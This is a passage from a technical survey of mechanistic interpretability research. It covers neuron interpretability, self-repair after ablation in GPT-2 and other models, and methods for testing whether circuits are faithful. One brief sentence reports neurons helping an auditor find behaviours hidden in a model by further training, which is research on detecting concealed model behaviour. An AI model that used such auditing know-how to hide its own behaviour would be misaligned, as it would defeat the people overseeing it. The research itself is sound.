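The heuristic and trigonometric accounts are partly compatible. Suppose a neuron reads the circle with period 10 in the helix for a sum $s$, and its input is $\cos(36^\circ \times (s - 5))$. The input peaks whenever $s$ ends in 5, so someone studying that neuron alone would reasonably describe it as a rule for sums ending in 5. A model could therefore build the sum by one method and turn it into an answer with many neurons that each look like a heuristic. The accounts differ on the earlier step, where the model combines $a$ and $b$. The patching tests show that the model uses the helix for $a + b$, but they do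 not by themselves show how the MLP layers construct it.

### Whether single neurons have readable meanings

The work on facts and numbers explains neurons in groups. For several years, most researchers doubted that single neurons were worth naming, because many respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by making each feature a direction across many neurons. Researchers turned to learned features, including the units of transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP layers. Early results for single neurons were poor, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. In one 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another study, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7%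 of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

Cammarata now thinks that neurons in modern models are mostly readable. Cammarata's essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles", because a gated neuron can do different things with each. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

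A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

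AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a stronger test was to predict the activations token by token and run the model with the predicted values. For strong activations, the predicted values undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most the test could undo. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

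These descriptions work best for strong activations, and a model may need many of those. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons each model must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The figure for the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested also depends on which neurons are counted. They left one always-active expert untouched, and including it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

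A circuit for one behaviour can need far fewer neurons than predicting all kinds of text does. As inneratom-ai notes, researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. The larger count matters to anyone who hopes to explain everything a model does on a token.

Shone and Dunlap approached the same question from the output side by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. For example, the "John" neuron responds to a hacking tool and to a Gospel, which seem unrelated if you look only at the inputs, but it adds the word "John" in both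 cases.

Moving neuron outputs between layers tested whether each layer represents concepts in its own way. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model to compress many features into the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not into its neurons, because compression in both places would create too much interference.

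In their second article, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical work on open models. Neurons found harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did even better. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden by further training.

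Facts remain hard to trace to a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so each path the model uses to recall it can be interpretable, even though the model uses several paths at once.

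## When the model compensates for a removed component

The name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference more than any other heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues remeasured every head's direct effect on the logits to see what had replaced them. Heads that had contributed little before now supplied most of the logit difference. The researchers took the eight with the largest effects that were not already in another group and called them backup name movers.

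These eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to the right name and copy it, much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and 11.2 favors the wrong name. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. The removal also changed the two negative heads, so that 11.10 lowered the logit difference by less and 10.7 raised it.

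This response, now usually called self-repair, makes ablation understate what a component does. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and later heads add 1.8 more when it is removed, ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.2. Someone who only ablated the name movers would have concluded that they hardly matter. Wang and colleagues found them because they used path patching, which holds the other heads fixed while measuring a head's direct effect.

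### How much of the lost effect returns

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they calculated how much every layer directly adds to the logit of the model's top token. Then they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, reran the later layers, and recalculated their direct contributions. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts to average out noise.

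For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect a drop at least that large, and larger if later layers depend on the removed one. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it by less after the removal.

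In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers did much of the compensating when an early layer was removed, but MLP layers did almost all of it when layer 23 of 32 was removed.

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads on ordinary text, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

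$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect},$$

where both changes concern the logit of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most heads contribute much on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

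Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, which was incomplete on average but varied widely from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes the model recovered almost none of the head's original contribution, and sometimes it overcompensated, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, which has sizeable direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the result of removal, so no fixed correction factor could turn an ablation result into the head's real contribution.

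### What changes after a removal

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even where no later head or MLP layer could have caused it. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP layer of a block run in parallel, so the output of a head in the last layer goes only to the final normalisation. Removing the head usually shortens the residual vector, and dividing by a smaller scale enlarges what remains, as with head A in the worked example of direct attribution. If $\sigma$ is the scale before the removal and $\sigma'$ the scale after it, then

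$$\Delta\,\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}.$$

Even a small change in scale can matter. If $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02 and one token leads another by 10 logits, the first term adds 0.2 logits to the lead.

In Pythia-160M, replacing head 11.2's output with its output on other text lowered the normalisation scale on 91% of the selected tokens. Replacing it with the mean lowered the scale on 99% of them, and replacing it with zero lowered the scale on all of them. Across many layers, normalisation restored very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, so I would not put much weight on the exact number.

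A second mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they removed head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most on a given token had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less.

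A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single one of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least a tenth of what head 30.8 had contributed. The neurons that respond vary with the prompt. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

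Later attention heads can change in a similar way. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has much less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' contributions after the three name movers were removed. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had not strongly opposed the answer before the removal. The researchers concluded that these heads use a different mechanism. The component of the residual stream along the predicted name's unembedding vector had little effect on self-repair, so the backup heads are probably responding to something else.

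### Why models do this

A trained model normally runs with all its heads, so it is odd that training would protect it against losing one. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero, because a model trained this way would benefit from spare components.

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it could still strengthen it in GPT-2. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training updates occasionally break components, which would also favor robustness to losing a component.

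Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a provisional guess at the next token and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The earliest head to detect that the job is needed does it and adds a signal to the residual stream that it is done. If a researcher removes that head, the residual stream still indicates that the job is needed, and a later head can respond. Repair would then be a by-product of the normal division of work within the model.

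Some evidence fits the idea that a head stops writing to the residual stream when what it would add is already there. The backup name movers do copy names in other text, and they start doing so on the Mary and John task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This transplant is a drastic intervention, however, because it also skips every component in between. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributes less as researchers add more of its own output to its input.

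Other heads behave differently. Some contribute more when they read their own output. The model does not seem to compensate at all when previous-token or induction heads are removed, although Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. The S-inhibition heads belong to a chain of specialised steps that later layers could not easily repeat. The hypothesis may describe some heads, but it is not a general account of how transformers work.

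### Opposition in the intact model

In both anti-erasure and copy suppression, one component already opposes another before anyone intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that such opposition is widespread. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. For random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama's, it would almost always be within 0.05 of zero.

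They then rescaled one layer's output in the input to the next. The next layer's opposition to that output increased almost linearly with the amount it received. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. Thus, if a layer normally opposes another layer's output, removing that output can make it look as if the layer is compensating for the loss.

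Neighbouring layers did not show this opposition in GPT-2 and Phi models, which use dropout. The dropout guess would suggest the reverse, though opposition between whole layers differs from backup heads in a circuit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is mostly this kind of standing opposition. They point out that a single ablation cannot distinguish it from a component that switches on when another fails. Here are two invented components and what each contributes to the right answer as an earlier signal weakens:

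| Strength of the earlier signal | 1 (normal) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Zero-ablating the signal raises both contributions by 0.7. Only the intermediate values show that the first component was responding to the signal throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the intervention, which they call the dose. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the preference for the right answer. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

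$$\frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution $E$ of a later unit by giving it the activation it has on the partner statement at the same dose and recording how far the right answer's lead fell. They compared the results with a straight line,

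$$E(\lambda) = \text{constant} + \gamma\lambda .$$

A unit with negative $\gamma$ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, so it acts as a counterweight, while a unit with positive $\gamma$ passes the signal on.

Of 81 later units, mostly neurons, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, neuron 7088 of layer 38 normally lowers the right answer's lead by 1.42 on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. When the core's values are swapped, it instead raises the lead by 0.47 and 0.61. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted each unit's contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of the unit's range.

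The researchers repeated the experiment on the Mary and John task, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads they tested in later layers responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times the next largest. Head 11.10's response was curved but became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7, so 11.10 seems to respond to the name movers largely through 10.7.

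### What remains of the earlier findings

The earlier measurements are still valid. Removing the name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, whatever the reason. The new account fits head 10.7 and the anti-erasure neurons well, since both already opposed something in the intact model. It is also compatible with iterative inference, because a head that copies a name less when an earlier head has already copied it would also have a negative slope. The slope describes how the head responds, but doesn't explain why training produced that response.

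The evidence is weaker for the backup name movers. Two of the eight are in layer 9 and cannot respond to other heads in that layer. Four of the remaining six are counterweights, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The last two, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response, although they are among the heads that most resemble name movers. The experiment left name mover 10.0 free and swapped the names instead of removing them, so it did not test what 10.1 and 10.6 do when all three name movers are gone. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may really switch on only after an ablation.

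The researchers chose the units in the main experiment because their output vectors raise or lower words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to other units may not hold elsewhere. The straight line is only an approximation, since a smooth curve predicted responses at intermediate doses better. The line fails beyond a dose of −1, where the responses level off.

Ahmad and colleagues checked three neurons for the effect of normalisation and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in them. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a value usually shortens the residual vector, but swapping one does not necessarily do so.

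The dose may also explain some of the noise in earlier work. For the invented head from before, which outputs 11 for "Mary" and 9 for "John", setting the output to 10 on a "Mary" prompt is a dose of 0, but setting it to zero is a dose of −10. Using a value from a random prompt gives a random dose. Even the mean gives a large dose on prompt pairs where the component's two activations are close together. For head 9.6, mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the prompt pairs.

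### Allowing for compensation

An analyst can start by comparing each component's direct effect with the total effect of patching it. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. Holding the final normalisation at its original scale shows how much of the gap comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which changes that scale most. They think partial repair rarely hides the most important components, because a few usually matter far more than the rest. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly left out, and on a narrow task the repair can be nearly complete, as it is for the name movers.

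Finding the backups requires removing several components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more, so it makes sense to remove a suspected primary group and then measure the other heads again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well this recovers the known backup name movers, using a score that is 1 if every backup head ranks above every other head and about 0.5 for a random ranking. The result depends on removing the right group. Removing the name movers along with one head from outside the circuit gave a score of 0.92, and removing them along with four gave 0.74. Removing other groups that did similar damage did not reproduce the ranking, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

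Varying the dose then helps identify the kind of compensation. Doses of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 stay between the values the component takes on the two prompts. If a later head's contribution changes steadily across these doses, the link between the two heads is already active in the intact model and belongs in the circuit. If the contribution stays flat and then jumps, the later head is more likely to be a true backup.

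## Checking a finished circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary and John task keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replace the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. A circuit can score this well and still miss part of the mechanism, and the score can change a lot with the details of the test. Researchers therefore use several other checks. Some test only which components matter, while others also test what those components compute.

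### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside $C$. Write $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without the components in a set $K$. Wang and colleagues set three requirements:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$ |
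| Minimality | For every component $v$ in $C$, there is some $K$ for which $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \rvert$ is large |

Completeness means that the circuit and the model still behave alike after both lose the same components. To see why faithfulness is not enough, take an invented model with two routes to the answer, A and B. The logit difference is 3 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does. A third component, D, does nothing.

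| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Components that fail minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | None |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | None |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | D |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. But if we remove A from both the first circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 3 through B. The minimality criterion includes the set $K$ for a similar reason. Removing A from the second circuit changes nothing, because B still works. If we remove B first, the circuit can't produce the answer without A, so A belongs in the circuit. Removing D has no effect for any choice of $K$.

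GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind, since other heads largely make up for the loss of the name movers. The full model's logit difference is 3.56, and the circuit's is 0.46 lower. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, although for some the change was only about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each group of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. When they instead built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference (unrelated to the 87% faithfulness score). These subsets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the subsets had in common. The completeness criterion as written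 covers every subset, so the circuit fails it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few minor heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it did better than the full circuit on faithfulness. But when they removed the same random subsets or whole groups of heads from the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the model.

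### The same circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a faithfulness test:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or complete paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt | Mean |
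| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit leaves out | Those the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Damage the clean run or restore the counterfactual run | Damage the clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Different options for the last two choices can look equivalent when they are not. Suppose one researcher damages everything outside the circuit in a clean run, and another restores the circuit's components in a counterfactual run. Both want the model to give its normal answer. In the first test, information from the clean prompt can travel only through the circuit, but in the second it can also leave a restored component through connections outside the circuit.

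Miller and colleagues then varied the test for the Mary and John circuit. They expressed each result as a percentage of the full model's logit difference, so 100% is a perfect match. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. The version of the test that best fits the original claim ablates edges at specific token positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% is still a mismatch, because the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong name than the full model does.

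Scores fell when ablation was applied at every token position. They also fell when it used values from individual prompts instead of means, although that difference was not statistically significant for edges. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output favored the wrong name. Miller and colleagues suggest that such results would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

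Even with Wang and colleagues' choices, smaller details matter. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means. It was also higher for prompts that name the giver first than for those that name the recipient first. The order of averaging matters too, as two invented prompts illustrate:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
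| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.05 | 2 | 98% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 538% |

Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave a lower score than averaging the percentages would have.

An average can also hide large errors on single prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Some of these outliers may come from dividing by a very small number, as in the second prompt above, but that explanation is less convincing for the wide middle range. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should vary little between prompts, because otherwise its average may come partly from errors that cancel out.

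Other circuits were just as sensitive to how they were tested. In one, a four-layer model without MLP layers predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, this circuit scored much higher with mean values than with values from other prompts. Its scores fell when they kept only the token positions that its discoverers had specified, so the circuit seems to matter at other positions too.

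Another circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When values throughout the model are replaced with averages, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they are replaced with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it is never right, because those values carry a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under the second test. The researchers who found it were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this score does not refute their work, but it shows how much of a low score can come from the replacement values.

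### The ablation partly defines the task

Even a model whose circuit is already known may not settle which test is right. Tracr builds such models by compiling short programs directly into transformer weights. One tiny example outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". Its connection for token positions matters under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another prompt.

Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the true circuit. They then tested three search methods that replace activations with values from other prompts, or estimate the effect of doing so, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the list of correct edges and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The methods had failed earlier partly because the correct circuit was defined using a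 different ablation from the one they used.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation and the measure used. In this model, choosing the ablation means deciding whether the task includes representing token positions.

Some tests are still better than others. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should test edges, and if they specify token positions, they should test those positions. Researchers have more freedom in choosing the replacement value, because that choice determines what the circuit is meant to explain.

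### Testing what each part computes

A circuit could get a perfect score on all of the tests so far even if its parts have the wrong labels. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) requires a claim about a model to include what each part computes. The researchers then replace activations in every way the claim implies is harmless, and measure how much worse the model performs.

Their example is a model that reads three numbers. According to the claim, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either condition holds. A further part, C, and the third number are irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the claim allows these replacements:

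| What to replace | Where the new value may come from |
|---|---|
| Output of A | Any input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4) |
| Output of D | Any input whose first or second number is above 3 |
| Output of C | Any input |
| Second and third numbers, as read by A | Any input |

The procedure works backwards from the output, choosing a new random input at each step from those the claim allows, and makes many replacements in the same run. If the claim is right, average performance should stay the same. Kissane and colleagues made one such replacement when they swapped the outputs of layers 5 and 6 between prompts that had in common only whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

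Causal scrubbing can refute a claim that a part carries only the stated information, or that a connection does not matter. It cannot catch every mistake. If A in fact signals that the first number is *not* above 3, the same inputs are still grouped together, so the replacements do not hurt the model's performance. Very vague claims also pass easily, because a claim such as "the whole model is one part that computes the answer" allows hardly any replacements.

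The method takes a lot of work because researchers must interpret every part and because it treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues consider it often impractical because there are so many paths. Redwood Research demonstrated it on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance and on induction heads in a two-layer model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching is a simpler version that does not require interpreting each part.

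Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Interchange interventions also make replacements that should change the answer, and check whether it changes as it would under a stated algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for the Mary and John task is to find whether the first or second name is repeated, then output the other one. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second name is repeated, so the algorithm outputs "Mary". If we change the repeated name's position from "second" to "first" within the algorithm, it outputs "John". If the S-inhibition heads represent this position, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that repeats the first name should make the model give "John" a higher probability than "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that, on average, it did when they reversed the position signal.

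The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same output after the same intervention. This score can refute a wrong algorithm, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that even when it is perfect, parts outside the proposed circuit may also affect the answer.

For example, take an algorithm that computes $v = 3x$ and then outputs $v + 2$. An invented model has three parts that compute $h = 3x$, $u = x$ and $w = -x$, and it outputs $h + u + w + 2$. The claim is that $h$ holds $v$. The input is 1, and the replacement values come from a run on the input 5:

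| Replacement | Algorithm's output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| $v$ in the algorithm, $h$ in the model | 17 | 17 |
| $u$ in the model only | 5 | 9 |

The claim about $h$ passes for every pair of inputs, even though $u$ and $w$ can change the answer. Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers until interventions on the stated parts matched the algorithm every time, and found that parts outside the circuit often still affected the output. A second check therefore has to replace the parts outside the circuit and confirm that the answer does not change.

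Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes another limitation. Researchers have to choose which part of the model to match with each variable, and if they choose badly, they can miss an algorithm that the model uses. Geiger (2025) places interchange interventions, causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis within one mathematical theory, causal abstraction, which studies when a simpler causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

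### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

A faithfulness score of 87% does not come with a standard for how high it should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. They allowed the probability to be up to 10 percentage points away from 50%.
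- Independence: after ablating the circuit, what remains of the model should have scores that are statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. Any relation means that some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges.

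They applied the tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, in a toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

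The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that passing the equivalence or independence test only means that they did not detect a difference, and they did not measure how often the tests miss one.

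The minimality result looks more damaging. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for comparing years, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head contributes, but their criterion let them remove other heads before testing each one. The test by Shi and colleagues removes an edge from the otherwise intact circuit, so in the example with two routes it would label both A and B unnecessary. Some of the removable edges in the Mary and John circuit could therefore be backups.

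Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with circuits made of random paths between the input and the logits. This is an easier test that any useful circuit should pass. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a random circuit that large can easily miss an essential edge. If there are 50 essential edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it contains all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. A random circuit the same size as the one being tested is even easier to beat, so beating it rules out little besides chance.

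The reverse comparison, removing the circuit and measuring the damage, can mislead. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more harm than removing the same number of edges from outside it. But with counterfactual values, ablating the whole of GPT-2 small did less harm than ablating only the circuit, on both of its tasks. This did not happen with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

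These tests need far more computation than a single score. For each GPT-2 circuit, the minimality test used 10,000 random edges, and the comparisons with random circuits used 100 circuits at each size.

### Models with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so a failed test might reflect a bad circuit or a bad test. Tracr models avoid this problem because they are compiled, so their true circuits are known. Both Tracr models passed all three tests by Shi and colleagues, which is some evidence that the tests work. But unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations, and they do not store several features in overlapping directions. A method could therefore work well on them and fail on a real language model.

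Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to get closer to trained models while keeping the circuit known. They started with an algorithm, assigned each of its steps to a head or MLP layer of a new transformer, and trained the transformer to give the right answers, respond to interventions on the assigned parts as the algorithm would, and keep its answer when they intervened on any other part. The benchmark now has 86 models, and 85 of them use algorithms from Tracr programs. The other model has six layers of four heads and uses a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

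The weights of these models are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models, but their circuits are known only for some kinds of ablation. Only the intended parts mattered when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with means or with values from other inputs, but other parts mattered too when they used zeros. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The result also fits Miller and colleagues' conclusion, because the training penalised only effects that vary between inputs, so a part outside the circuit could still supply a constant that the model needs.

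InterpBench models are tiny, and each performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. A method that fails on InterpBench is unlikely to work on a large model, but success there is much weaker evidence that a method will work on one. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a minimum that methods should meet.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Another check is to use the circuit to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a sentence that repeated "Mary". GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of prompts, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. They predicted the direction correctly but gave no figure in advance, so any clear fall would have counted as a success.

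Predictions of this kind need to be compared with those someone could make without looking inside the model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for tools that read a model's activations, though not for circuits. AI agents with the tools predicted the effects of changes to a prompt no better than agents that only read the transcript.

The description of a single head can also be tested on other text. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still be right for the original task, but it is too broad as a description of the head.

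They also tested whether heads with the same label are interchangeable. They swapped the QK matrices of two heads, and separately the OV matrices, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Swapping name mover 10.0 with other name movers changed the output less than swapping it with heads from other groups. This supports the grouping, but two heads could pass this test even if the label they share is wrong.

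AI agents can now do much of this work, but their agreement with published labels can be weak evidence that the labels are right, because they may remember them. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, could list the heads of the Mary and John circuit and their roles from memory. However, Haklay and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped when they scrambled most of the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone.

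### Searching for inputs on which the circuit fails

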